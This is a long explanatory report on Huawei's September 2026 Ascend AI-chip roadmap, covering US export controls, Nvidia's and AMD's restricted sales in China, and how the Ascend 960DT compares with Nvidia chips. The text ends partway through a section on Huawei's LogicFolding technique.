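# What Huawei's September 2026 Ascend roadmap means for US export controls and the AI race

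## What did Huawei announce, and what do US export controls restrict?

Huawei, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment, phones and computers, also designs Ascend, a series of processors, called AI accelerators or AI chips, that train and run artificial intelligence models. The American company Nvidia leads the world market for such chips. The United States has restricted what Huawei can buy since 2019. Since October 2022 it has also restricted sales to China as a whole of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. These export controls require a government licence for a sale or bar it outright. The Commerce Department, which writes the controls, justified the 2022 rules on the grounds that advanced computing is used in weapons and military planning.

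On 17 September 2026, Huawei said its next AI chip, the Ascend 960DT, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months ahead of plan. US export controls are meant to slow this kind of development, so commentators took the date as evidence about whether they work. Huawei mostly announced dates that day, and weighing them as evidence requires distinguishing them from chips that customers have received in volume and from AI models that a laboratory has trained on those chips.

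### The new dates

David Wang (Wang Tao), one of several executives who take turns as Huawei's chairman, gave the opening keynote at Huawei Connect, the company's annual conference in Shanghai. Huawei's English release, newswit's *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD* (2026), titles the speech "Advancing the Agentic World, Building a Solid Silicon Foundation". The dates are in the longer Chinese release, 财经网's *华为全联接大会2026启幕* (2026). In it, Huawei reported that the Ascend 960 chip was developed faster than expected and would double its predecessor's performance.

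Wang revised a roadmap that Eric Xu, another rotating chairman, had presented at the same conference a year earlier. In that speech, whose text Huawei published, Xu promised three series of chips in three years: the 950 (the 950PR and 950DT), the 960 and the 970. TrendForce's *Huawei Unveils Ascend 950 with In-House HBM in 2026* (2025) listed the planned release quarters.

| Product | Date in the 2025 roadmap | Date in September 2026 |
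|---|---|---|
| Ascend 960DT | Q4 2027 (one date for all 960 chips) | Q1 2027 |
| Ascend 960PR | Q4 2027 (one date for all 960 chips) | Q3 2027 |
| Ascend 970 | Q4 2028 | 2028 |
| Ascend 980 | not on the roadmap | 2029 |

Nearly all of the acceleration is in the 960DT. The 960PR is due only one quarter earlier than previously planned, the 970 is still due in the same year, and the 980 is a new chip at the end of the roadmap. In the 960 series, the DT chip, which suits training, comes before the PR chip, which suits the early stage of answering a query. This reverses the order in the 950 series, where the PR chip was due three quarters before the DT chip.

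Huawei says the 960DT will be 就绪 ("ready") in early 2027. *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, calls this a "launch". Neither word indicates when customers will receive chips in quantity. Once a sample works, the factory still has to produce enough chips without defects, Huawei has to test them in complete systems, and customers have to adapt their software before the chips can fill a data centre.

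The 950 series gives some idea of how long this takes. *Huawei Pioneers a New Computing Architecture for the AI Era* (LiveNews.co.nz, 2026) contains Huawei's summary of Xu's session with journalists on the day of Wang's speech. The 950PR, due in the first quarter of 2026, was on the market by then, but Xu described the total supply as "not very big". Large systems with the 950DT, due in the fourth quarter, were still being tested, and Xu expected large-scale supply at the end of 2026 or early in 2027. So Huawei seems to be keeping roughly to its dates, but supply in volume is coming later, at least for the 950PR. On Xu's timing, the 960DT would be ready about a quarter after the 950DT begins to ship in bulk. That is oddly soon for a company that promises one generation a year, which suggests that "ready" may mean something less than volume supply.

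Huawei sells its chips for large-scale training in supernodes (branded SuperPoD), which are groups of chips with links so fast that they work as one machine. In September 2025 CGTN (2025), the Chinese state broadcaster, reported that the supernode for the 960 would launch in the fourth quarter of 2027. A year later the journalist 董 (2026), in *华为全联接大会*, relayed a Chinese press report that an air-cooled version would reach the market in the third quarter of 2027 and a liquid-cooled version in the fourth. The Atlas 960E, which Wang unveiled on stage, is fully liquid-cooled, so if that report is right, the flagship machine is still due in the fourth quarter even though the chip has moved forward by three quarters. Huawei may sell the 960DT earlier in smaller servers, but it has not announced a date for that.

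### What Huawei has delivered

The one substantial delivery figure in the speech concerns an older chip. Wang said that Huawei had shipped more than 1,000 supernodes to more than 370 customers. AsiaOne noted that Wang did not name the customers, break down the shipments or say how many chips a supernode can hold. Huawei's Chinese release identifies the 1,000 as systems with the Ascend 910C, the chip it was selling in 2025, and TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026) does the same. 董 attributed the 1,000 to the newer 950, which would make them far stronger evidence of progress, but Huawei's own wording rules that out.

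The figure still represents real growth. In September 2025, CGTN reported that Xu had counted more than 300 supernodes at more than 20 customers. Going by these rounded totals, Huawei has since added about 700 machines and 350 customers, or two machines per new customer. This suggests many modest installations rather than a few giant ones of the kind laboratories use to train their largest models.

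Huawei said in its release that supernodes built on the 950 are already in commercial use at scale, but it gave no number. Xu said the same day that the 950DT systems were still being tested. These statements seem to conflict, but they can both be true if the machines already in use contain the 950PR, or if Huawei is using "at scale" loosely.

Apart from the dates, the claim that drew most attention was that Huawei can join up to one million processors in a single cluster, which connects many supernodes. That figure is a design limit. Huawei says one network layout for the Atlas 960E reaches 512,000 chips and a more elaborate one reaches a million. TechNode's *huawei launches new superpods and superclusters at huawei connect 2025* (2025) had already reported a plan for over one million chips with the 960 and over 500,000 with the 950. So far, Huawei is deploying and testing a cluster of 256,000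 cards (circuit boards that carry the AI processors), according to LiveNews.co.nz. Liao Heng, chief scientist of Huawei's chip-design arm HiSilicon, told journalists that clusters of this size are for training, and that their size also reflects how much electricity one data centre campus in China can draw.

Wang also said that Huawei had developed 11 chips around UnifiedBus, its technology for linking the parts of a large system. They include the Ascend processors and chips for general computing, networking, storage and management. Huawei says the designs are finished but gave no shipment numbers. The only figure Huawei gave on AI models was that developers have trained more than 40 from scratch on Ascend chips and CANN, the software layer for programming them. Huawei's release does not include the models' names or sizes, and all of them must have used chips older than the 960.

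Some early reactions conflated these things. The Associated Press, in ABC News' *Huawei unveils new chip technologies* (2026), noted that the speech came a week before an expected meeting in Washington between Presidents Trump and Xi, and quoted George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy. Chen said that Huawei had "achieved this upgrade in just a year" and that this would heighten American anxiety. That year is the time between Huawei's two announcements. When Chen spoke, the training version of the older system was still in testing, and the newer system was at least three quarters away from the market.

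### What an AI chip consists of

The controls apply at different stages of making an AI chip, which is sold as one product but assembled from several pieces of silicon.

The central component is the processor die, a piece of silicon with tens of billions of transistors, and there are often two or more side by side. The die multiplies and adds very large grids of numbers, which is most of the computation an AI model requires. Nvidia and Huawei design their own dies, but TSMC in Taiwan manufactures Nvidia's, and SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, manufactures Huawei's. The factory uses light to print the circuit onto a silicon wafer layer by layer, a step called lithography. Finer patterns fit more transistors into the same area, and each transistor needs less electricity. The industry calls each generation of manufacturing technology a process node and labels it in nanometres, with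 smaller numbers for denser chips.

High-bandwidth memory (HBM) sits beside the die. Ordinary memory can't supply numbers as fast as a processor can use them, which leaves the processor idle. HBM supplies them faster because it is right next to the processor and consists of stacked memory dies with thousands of vertical connections running through them. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of the world's supply. TrendForce named Huawei's self-developed memory as a key feature of the 950.

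During packaging, the manufacturer mounts the die and memory on a common base with extremely fine wiring. A fault at this stage can waste expensive parts that worked on their own.

Finally, chips are linked to each other by copper wires over short distances and optical fibre over longer ones. No large model fits on one chip, so chips constantly exchange partial results and sit idle while they wait for each other. Huawei said in its release that this takes up more than 40 percent of training time in large clusters of conventional servers. The links are especially important to Huawei because, as AsiaOne explained, a Chinese company that cannot freely buy the best foreign chips can make up computing power by joining more domestic ones, but only if they exchange data quickly enough.

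### Training and inference

Training builds a model. The chips run huge amounts of text or other data through it, measure how far off its predictions are, and slightly adjust its parameters (the numbers that store what it has learned), repeating this for weeks or months. All the chips have to combine their results for each adjustment before starting the next, so training depends heavily on fast links between them and on reliable machines.

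Inference, or running the finished model for users, has two stages. Prefill processes the user's whole query at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic but demands less of the memory. Decode then produces the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip must read the model's active parameters from memory again for every token. If those parameters take up 100 gigabytes and the memory delivers 4,000 gigabytes a second, the chip can produce at most 40 tokens a second for a single user, however fast its arithmetic. Serving many users together lets the chip use each read for all of them, but memory speed is still usually the limit.

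Huawei's product names reflect this. PR stands for prefill and recommendation (recommendation systems choose, for example, which video an app shows next), and these chips can use cheaper, slower memory. DT stands for decode and training, which need faster memory. The chip that Huawei has moved forward to early 2027 is a DT chip, so it depends more on HBM, which the United States has restricted since 2024.

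### What the controls restrict

Washington built up its export controls over several years, and they work in different ways. Forrester's *Huawei Connect 2025* mentions rules that block access to Nvidia's high-end chips and to the most advanced lithography machines, and credits them with pushing Huawei to build a domestic supply chain.

The oldest of these controls concerns Huawei itself. In May 2019 the Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List. Nobody may export American goods, software or technology to organisations on this list without a licence. Huawei could still have chips made abroad until 2020, when the department blocked this with its foreign direct product rule. Under this rule, the United States claims authority over foreign goods made with American technology, which practically every advanced chip factory uses. TSMC, which had manufactured Huawei's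 best chips, stopped shipping to it in September 2020. Without a licence, Huawei cannot lawfully have TSMC make the dies it designs for Ascend chips, so it has to turn to SMIC, which the department added to the Entity List in December 2020. The listing can also affect buyers. In May 2025 the department warned that companies using Ascend 910-series chips risked breaking American law, because Huawei had probably obtained the chips in violation of the controls.

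Restrictions on chipmaking machines limit how SMIC can manufacture the chips Huawei designs. China has never received the most important of these machines, which use extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography and are made only by ASML of the Netherlands. They print with light of 13.5 nanometres wavelength, compared with 193 nanometres in the previous generation. Under American pressure, the Dutch government has withheld an export licence for them since 2019. In October 2022 the United States added its own controls on equipment for Chinese factories that make advanced processors or memory, and barred Americans from supporting such factories without a licence. Japan and the Netherlands restricted more of their machines in 2023. Without EUV, SMIC has to expose the finest layers of the Ascend die several times with older machines, which takes longer, costs more and leaves more room for defects. Nvidia's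 chips are not affected, because TSMC, which makes them, is free to buy EUV machines.

In December 2024 the Commerce Department extended its controls to HBM, requiring a licence for sales to China of every type then in production. The rule again applied to foreign factories that use American technology, so it covered the two South Korean producers as well as Micron. Huawei needs this memory to assemble Ascend chips, because a finished die is of little use without memory mounted beside it. It can use stock from before the rule, or Chinese memory from companies such as CXMT, the country's leading memory maker. But the department tightened its controls on machines for making advanced memory at the same time, which makes the Chinese substitute harder to produce. These limits on machines and memory are a large part of why Xu, when asked how Huawei would win over AI laboratories, answered that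 the question was how much it could supply.

The controls on finished AI chips affect the buying of an Nvidia chip and leave the making of an Ascend alone. The October 2022 rule caught chips that exceeded one threshold for computing speed and another for the speed of their links. Nvidia responded with versions for China that had slower links and nearly the same computing power, and a year later the department dropped the link test. Since October 2023 the main measure has been total processing performance:

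total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × length of each number in bits

A chip can do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers (the FP8 format) as on 16-bit ones, so multiplying its speed by the bit length gives about the same score whichever format the manufacturer advertises. The main threshold is 4,800. Nvidia's A100, from 2020, does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and scores 4,992, just over the threshold. The H100, from 2022, does about 1,980 trillion on 8-bit numbers and scores more than 15,800. A second test, based on performance relative to die area, covers smaller chips that a buyer could combine to the same effect.

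Washington has since licensed particular Nvidia and AMD models for sale to China. Ascend chips sold inside China don't have to meet the rule's threshold, so the rule, unlike the others, has helped Huawei by keeping its strongest competitor's best products out of China. AsiaOne lists the controls among the reasons for Huawei's rise as a supplier of AI chips.

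## How far are Nvidia and AMD shut out of China?

Nvidia and its smaller American rival AMD sell very few AI chips to data centres in China, because Washington has licensed only small amounts of the better chips and Beijing has kept Chinese companies from buying much of what the licences allow. The two companies are therefore almost shut out of the Chinese market for new AI chips. But Nvidia still sells other products in China, and Chinese companies still get computing power from Nvidia chips that they bought earlier, smuggled in or rent abroad.

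### What Washington allowed

Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the October 2023 rules. It scores about 2,400 on total processing performance, half the main threshold and less than a sixth of the H100's score. But its memory is faster than the H100's, so it generates text well. AMD made the MI308, a reduced chip, for the same market.

In April 2025 the US government told both companies that they needed licences for these chips. Nvidia (2026) said in its August 2026 report to US securities regulators that the requirement covers any chip that matches the H20's memory bandwidth, the bandwidth of its links to other chips, or a combination of the two. The government was now restricting a chip for how fast it moves data, even though it computed slowly enough to meet the existing limits. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use, and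 AMD took one of about $800 million.

The policy changed within months. In August 2025 President Trump confirmed that Nvidia and AMD could sell the two chips in China if they gave the government 15 percent of the revenue. When Nvidia held its call with investors that month, officials had said they expected the 15 percent but had not yet published a regulation, according to VectorShift's summary of the call. The transcript in FactSet's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) shows that some Chinese customers already had licences, but Nvidia had shipped nothing under them. Nvidia thought it might sell $2 billion to $5 billion of H20s in the next quarter if the politics allowed. By late October it had sold about $50 million in total under the licences, as Game Industry Library (2025) reported from Nvidia's next filing.

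Trump went further on 8 December 2025, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers and that the US government would take 25 percent. The H200 has the same processor as the H100, with larger and faster memory, and does more than six times as much arithmetic as the H20. In January 2026 the Commerce Department wrote this into its rules. It began judging applications to export such chips case by case, instead of presuming it would refuse them, and capped shipments to China at half the volume sold to American customers.

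The government collects its 25 percent through an import tariff, because the US constitution forbids taxes on exports. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, so a chip bound for China would not normally enter the United States. But Nvidia's licences require an inspection in the United States before delivery, and the chips incur the tariff when they arrive there. Nvidia says it has not managed to pass any of the tariff on to its customers.

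The first H200 licences came in February 2026 and covered "small amounts" for named customers. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips remain barred. Nvidia would therefore have regained only a small part of the market even if Beijing had accepted every licensed chip.

### What Beijing blocked

Nvidia says its licensed sales of both the H20 and the H200 "were restricted by the PRC government". Beijing has done this mostly through summonses, instructions to companies and pressure, without publishing a general ban.

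At the end of July 2025, as Washington was reopening H20 sales to China, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had hidden features that could track it or shut it down. Members of Congress had proposed making such features compulsory. Nvidia replied that the H20 has no built-in vulnerabilities, but says the public questioning discouraged customers. In September the Financial Times reported that the same regulator had told China's largest technology companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had adapted for China. Reuters reported in November that new data centres with state funding had to use domestic AI chips, and that those less than 30 percent complete had to remove any foreign chips.

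Nvidia also faces a legal threat from China's antitrust regulators. China had approved its purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, on condition that Nvidia treat Chinese customers fairly. On 15 September 2025, the regulators published a preliminary finding that Nvidia had discriminated against Chinese buyers by offering them weaker products to comply with US export controls. By that reasoning, Nvidia could face penalties in China for selling the weaker chips that US rules allow.

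Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that it could not "create and deliver a competitive product for wide distribution" in China's data centres and have both the US and Chinese governments approve it. It said it was "effectively foreclosed" from that market and that this was helping its competitors.

Nvidia has an interest in this account, since it wants looser rules and would rather blame governments than its products. There is also some evidence that customers had alternatives to the H20, which was by then a weak product at a high price. Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025) quotes Colette Kress, Nvidia's chief financial officer, blaming the missing H20 orders on both geopolitics and "the increasingly competitive market in China".

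That explanation works less well for the H200. Liang (2026), in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China*, reported in August that Huawei's older chip was already sold out and that domestic chips could not fully replace the H200. Chinese companies short of domestic chips would presumably have bought more H200s if their government had let them. So Beijing is probably the main reason that Nvidia has not reached the low limit Washington set on sales.

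### What Nvidia and AMD still earn

Nvidia shipped its first H200s to China under the new licences in the quarter that ended on 26 July 2026, according to TNW's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China* (2026). These shipments brought in less than 1 percent of its $89.0 billion data-centre revenue, or less than $890 million. Nvidia had estimated the Chinese data-centre market at about $50 billion for 2025. It took a $0.4 billion charge for H200 inventory and purchase commitments as demand shrank.

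Nvidia assumed no revenue from "data center compute" in China, its term for AI chips and the systems built around them, in every quarterly forecast it published in 2026. On that basis, it forecast total revenue of $108 billion in August and, in November, $130 billion for the quarter to the end of January 2027 (secwatch.observer, *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY*, 2026). The company evidently sees no Chinese orders firm enough to plan around. Some chips could still ship, since Nvidia had also assumed zero for the quarter in which the first H200s went out.

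Nvidia has grown quickly without those orders. It reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, up 110 percent from a year earlier. Fortune (2025) described its data-centre chip sales to China as already "essentially nil" in that earlier quarter.

Nvidia's accounts seem to contradict this, because they still show billions of dollars in revenue from customers headquartered in China (including Hong Kong). These figures classify revenue by where Nvidia's direct customers have their headquarters. The table uses the August 2026 filing, and the figure for each April quarter is the half-year total minus the July quarter.

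| Quarter ended | Revenue from customers headquartered in China | Share of Nvidia's total |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | $9.66 billion | 21.9% |
| July 2025 | $3.99 billion | 8.5% |
| April 2026 | $4.55 billion | 5.6% |
| July 2026 | $7.88 billion | 8.2% |

The drop in mid-2025 follows the licence requirement for the H20. The rise a year later is harder to explain. Licensed H200s account for at most $0.89 billion of the latest figure, $7.88 billion. Nvidia can also sell gaming and workstation chips in China without a licence, but these cannot account for all the rest, because China would have had to buy nearly all of the $7.2 billion in PC, workstation and similar products that Nvidia sold worldwide that quarter. Much of the rest is probably data-centre equipment that Chinese-headquartered manufacturers bought to build servers for customers elsewhere. Nvidia warns that the end customer and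 the shipping destination may differ from the location of the headquarters. Nvidia therefore still does substantial business with Chinese companies, but the $7.88 billion is a poor measure of how many AI chips reach China.

AMD had more success with its licences, at least for a time. It reported about $390 million of MI308 sales to China for the last quarter of 2025, nearly eight times what Nvidia had earned from licensed H20s by that October. This was about 7 percent of AMD's data-centre revenue, so it was not shut out in that quarter, but it expected only about $100 million in the next one. AMD's data-centre revenue has since reached $8.5 billion a quarter (Kovar, 2026, *AMD Data Center Revenue Soars 97 Percent On AI, EPYC Demand*), which includes ordinary server processors as well as AI chips. Chinese sales of $100 million would now be little more than 1 percent of that revenue.

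### Has Huawei overtaken Nvidia in China?

Eric Xu, the Huawei chairman who presented the 2025 roadmap, told journalists that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market was hard to measure, but that Ascend should already have passed it, based on the data Huawei could gather. His remarks come from notes of the session relayed in Huxiu's *华为AI芯片，不够卖了* (2026) ("Huawei's AI chips: not enough to sell"). The notes give neither a share nor a method, so it is unclear whether Xu was comparing chips, revenue or computing power, and whether he meant this year's sales or everything now in use.

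For sales of new chips in 2026, the claim is easy to believe, because Nvidia's licensed sales are so small. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026), a Bloomberg report, says that the AI company DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Ascend 950DT chips in one data centre. Reuters, as cited by Huxiu, put the asking price of a 950DT card at more than 250,000 yuan. At that price, the order would cost at least 40 billion yuan, or more than $5 billion. That is about six times the maximum Nvidia could have earned from H200 sales in China in the July quarter. DeepSeek may not receive all the chips it plans to install, and such a large buyer may pay less than the asking price. But even if Huawei fell well short of that order, it could still sell more than Nvidia.

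Independent estimates point the same way, though they cover different periods:

- IDC, a market research firm, counted about 4 million AI accelerator cards shipped in China in 2025. It gave Nvidia about 55 percent and Huawei about 20 percent.
- Bernstein, an investment research firm, forecast around the end of 2025 that Huawei would take about half of the market in 2026 and Nvidia about 8 percent.
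- Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company's share in China had fallen from 95 percent to zero.

IDC's figure doesn't necessarily contradict Huang's, because IDC counted a full year that began before the H20 needed a licence, while Huang was describing the position that autumn. IDC also counts every card equally, regardless of performance. If Bernstein's forecast was roughly right, Huawei passed Nvidia in annual sales during 2026, which fits what Xu said in September.

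Nvidia probably still leads in installed chips, because data centres keep them for years and Nvidia dominated the market until recently. Huawei isn't taking over all of Nvidia's former business. Huxiu cites a Reuters report that Iluvatar CoreX, a smaller Chinese chip designer, had doubled its shipments to ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, to 100,000 processors in 2026, including some it had meant to keep for itself. Xu said in the same session that Ascend was far from meeting demand within China.

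### The Nvidia chips that China still uses

China's leading AI laboratories still largely train their models on Nvidia chips and use more domestic chips to run them, according to The Straits Times. They get Nvidia computing power in three ways besides the new licences, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

The first is stock they bought legally. Until October 2023 Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, versions of its AI chips with slower chip-to-chip links. DeepSeek trained V3, the model that made it famous around the start of 2025, on 2,048 H800s. Nvidia then sold the H20 until April 2025. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in mid-2024 that Nvidia would deliver more than a million H20s that year.

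Analysts often convert a mixed stock of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of H100s with the same peak speed. An H20 does about 15 percent as much arithmetic as an H100, so a million H20s equal about 150,000 H100-equivalents. This conversion is a fair guide to what the chips add for training, but it understates the H20's usefulness for generating text, where its fast memory matters more.

Smuggling is the hardest to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. If most of those 140,000 chips were as powerful as the H100, they added about as much raw computing power as the million H20s that Nvidia sold legally. At the low end of the range, smuggled chips would have added very little. The Financial Times later found that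 at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips had reached China in the three months after the US restricted the H20.

In September 2026 The Straits Times said the smuggling of Nvidia's most advanced chips continued "in modest quantities". This may still be consistent with the higher estimates for 2024, which included older chips. Newer systems are also harder to smuggle. Nvidia sells many Blackwell chips in liquid-cooled cabinets that hold 72 of them and weigh more than a tonne, while smugglers could move H100s in ordinary eight-chip servers.

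Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, which is generally legal. The export rules cover the sale and shipment of hardware. They apply to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever it operates, so ByteDance would need a licence to buy H100s for its own data centre in Malaysia. But a Malaysian company can buy the chips and sell ByteDance computing time on them over the internet. Nvidia records sales by where the buyer is headquartered, so its revenue from China leaves out most of this demand.

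Chinese companies can rent chips abroad that they are barred from importing. In November 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, had secured access to about 2,300 Blackwell chips in a Jakarta data centre, equivalent in peak speed to more than 5,000 H100s. The Financial Times reported the same month that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest models in data centres in Southeast Asia. Any national total is a guess, because cloud companies rarely disclose who rents their chips or for how long.

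Renting also leaves Chinese companies exposed to a change in American law. In its August filing, Nvidia warned investors about the Remote Access Security Act, a bill in Congress that could stop cloud companies from serving any customer with a Chinese parent. If the bill passed, a laboratory that trains abroad could lose access to the chips it rents, though chips already in China would keep running.

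## How does the Ascend 960 compare with Nvidia's chips?

On paper, the Ascend 960DT does arithmetic about as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Its memory is about as large and fast as that of Nvidia's B300, from 2025. Rubin, Nvidia's newest generation, is nearly nine times as fast as the 960DT in the FP4 format. Huawei tries to make up the difference by joining thousands of chips into one machine, which works better for some tasks than for others and uses a lot of electricity.

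### Chip against chip

The table lists peak "dense" speeds in petaflops (PFLOPS), or thousands of trillions of operations per second. Dense speeds exclude the gain from skipping zeros, which often doubles the advertised number. The 950DT figures come from Huawei's technical white paper, as summarised by Lockwood, an engineer who publishes notes on AI hardware. The Nvidia figures come from the company's own specifications.

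| Chip | FP8 speed | FP4 speed | Memory | Memory bandwidth | First shipments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 144 GB | 4 TB/s | due Q4 2026 |
| Huawei Ascend 960DT | 2 PFLOPS | 4 PFLOPS | up to 288 GB | 9.6 TB/s | "ready" Q1 2027 |
| Nvidia H100 | 2 PFLOPS | not supported | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 2022 |
| Nvidia H200 | 2 PFLOPS | not supported | 141 GB | 4.8 TB/s | 2024 |
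| Nvidia B300 | 4.5 PFLOPS | 13.5 PFLOPS | 288 GB | 8 TB/s | 2025 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 17.5 PFLOPS | 35 PFLOPS | 288 GB | 22 TB/s | second half of 2026 |

Wang gave the 960DT's two speeds, memory size and bandwidth in a September 2026 keynote, and the reporter 李 (2026) recorded all four in *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*. Huawei left them out of its written releases, which gave totals for a supernode of 4,096 chips. Those totals match the speeds, since 8 EFLOPS (8,000 PFLOPS) at FP8 works out at 1.95 PFLOPS per chip. They match the memory size less well, since the supernode's maximum of 1 petabyte works out at about 244 GB per chip. Huawei either rounded down or plans to give some chips less than 288 GB.

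Wang was mostly repeating the 2025 roadmap. Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, had already promised the same speeds for the 960 and twice the 950's memory. Wccftech's *Huawei Showcases Its Highly Competitive AI Chip Roadmap* listed the 288 GB and the 9.6 TB/s in its coverage of that plan, along with 2.2 TB/s for links to other chips. The 2.2 TB/s figure still comes from the 2025 roadmap. So Huawei has brought the DT chip forward without making it more powerful. It did improve the 960PR. According to 李, Wang promised 8 PFLOPS at FP4 for that chip, twice the 2025 figure for the 960 series and as much as Xu had promised for the 970.

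Judging by the previous generation, these figures are best read as upper limits. Xu promised 1 PFLOPS at FP8 for the 950 chips, but Lockwood lists two versions of the 950PR with 0.92 and 0.80 PFLOPS. The slower one went on sale in March 2026 in a card with 112 GB of memory instead of the planned 128 GB. Chipmakers commonly switch off faulty cores and sell the chip as a slower model. Huawei lists the 950DT with 36, 32 or 28 cores, and only the 36-core version reaches the full speed in the table.

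### How far behind is the 960DT?

At FP8, the 960DT matches Nvidia's H100, which started shipping in late 2022. If Huawei meets its new date, it will be a little over four years behind Nvidia, compared with about five on the old schedule.

At FP4, the B300 is 3.4 times as fast as the 960DT and Rubin is 8.75 times as fast. This gap is harder to express in years, because no Nvidia chip has had an FP4 speed near 4 PFLOPS. The H100 can't compute in FP4, and the B200, which introduced the format to Nvidia's data-centre chips in late 2024, reaches about 9 PFLOPS. The 960DT will have less than half that speed more than two years later.

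Huawei is much closer to Nvidia in memory. The 960DT has as much memory as the B300 and reads it 20 percent faster, which puts it less than two years behind. This matters most for generating text. If a model's active parameters take up 100 GB, a single 960DT could produce at most 96 tokens a second for one user, compared with 80 on a B300 and 220 on a Rubin. The 960DT also has twice the memory and bandwidth of the H200, the best Nvidia chip that Washington licenses for China, and about the same arithmetic speed. All this depends on Huawei getting enough fast memory, which is in short supply.

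Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI, published a larger estimate of the gap before Huawei announced its new dates. It expected Nvidia's lead per chip to grow from about 7 times in 2026 to roughly 17.5 times in 2027. Epoch didn't name the two chips behind the second figure, but two pairs would produce it:

- Rubin's 35 PFLOPS at FP4 is 17.5 times the 950's 2 PFLOPS.
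- Rubin Ultra, the next version, would also be 17.5 times as fast as the 960 if it doubled Rubin's speed to 70 PFLOPS.

Epoch probably meant Rubin and the 950. It notes reports that Rubin Ultra systems have been delayed to 2028, and its central estimate for the Rubin Ultra chip is only 38 PFLOPS. Under the old schedule, the 950 would also have remained Huawei's best chip for most of 2027.

If the 960DT arrives in early 2027, Rubin's 35 PFLOPS will be 8.75 times its 4 PFLOPS. This gap is the same whichever pair of chips Epoch was comparing, because Rubin will be Nvidia's best chip then. Nvidia also advertises 50 PFLOPS for Rubin in inference, using a technique that compresses data as the chip runs, which would make the gap 12.5 times. Compared with the old plan, the new date halves the gap for about nine months but doesn't change where Huawei expected to be at the end of 2027.

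Nvidia's lead will probably grow and shrink as each company releases new chips. A Rubin Ultra with 38 PFLOPS would be 9.5 times as fast as the 960DT. The Ascend 970, due in 2028 with a planned 8 PFLOPS, would cut that ratio to less than 5, but Nvidia plans to ship its next generation, Feynman, in the same year. Epoch expects the 970 to be the first Ascend that comes close to the B200. If the 970 ships in late 2028, as originally planned, Huawei would again be about four years behind.

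The 950DT's lower price makes up for some of this. Epoch assumed that a 950DT costs about $20,000 and a B300 about $40,000. At those prices, the B300 gives 3.4 times as much FP4 speed per dollar, and the two chips tie on memory bandwidth per dollar. But at the roughly $35,000 asking price that Reuters reported for a 950DT card, the B300 gives nearly six times as much speed per dollar and 1.75 times as much bandwidth. Chinese companies can't legally import a B300, so for them the comparison is mostly theoretical.

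### Why Nvidia stays ahead

A designer can fit more arithmetic units into a chip by using denser transistors, making each die larger or putting more dies in one package. The gains from these methods multiply, and Nvidia can use all three.

The export controls have their greatest effect on transistor density. Epoch estimates that N+3, SMIC's best process in mass production, fits 113 million transistors per square millimetre. TSMC's N3P process, which it uses for Nvidia's Rubin chips, fits about 224 million. Epoch expects SMIC, without EUV machines, to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process this decade, while TSMC has a 1.6-nanometre-class process due by 2028. Epoch therefore expects TSMC to still fit about twice as many transistors into the same area through 2030.

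Larger dies have their own problem, which is that one badly placed defect can ruin a die. If defects fall at random across a wafer, a simple formula gives the share of dies without any:

share of good dies = e^(−defects per mm² × die area in mm²)

In Epoch's example, if 70 percent of the dies for a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip had no defects, only 12 percent of 800 mm² dies would have none. By the same formula, the figure is about 18 percent at 665 mm², roughly the size of each of the two dies in the older Ascend 910C, and 35 percent at 400 mm², the size Huawei chose for the 950. The real defect rates are not public, and many imperfect dies can still be used with their faulty cores switched off. But the formula shows why Huawei would shrink its dies when it came to depend more on SMIC. The smaller die leaves the 950 with about half as much silicon for arithmetic as Nvidia's Blackwell chips,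 which have two dies near the maximum size of roughly 850 mm².

Huawei's next gains will have to come mainly from packaging. Epoch expects SMIC to make the 960 on the same N+3 process as the 950, so doubling the speed will probably require larger dies or more of them. For the 970, SMIC will probably move to N+4, which is only about 20 percent denser. Huawei plans to quadruple speed between the 950 and the 970. Denser transistors would provide a factor of about 1.2, so other changes would have to provide the remaining factor of about 3.3.

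A single fault can also ruin more parts in a bigger package. If a 960DT needs about twice the silicon and memory of a 950DT, Huawei could make only about half as many chips from the same supplies. The 960DT could then arrive early without adding much to the total computing power Huawei produces.

Nvidia is using larger packages too. TSMC plans to increase package area from 5.5 times the maximum area of a single die in 2026 to 9.5 times in 2027 and 14 times in 2028.

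### LogicFolding

Huawei's long-term plan for getting around SMIC's limits is a technique it calls LogicFolding, which splits a processor's circuits across two or more layers of silicon and bonds the layers face to face. The transistors stay the same size, but nearly twice as many fit in each square millimetre of the chip's footprint. Some signals also travel through a short vertical connection instead of a long wire across the die, which saves time and power.

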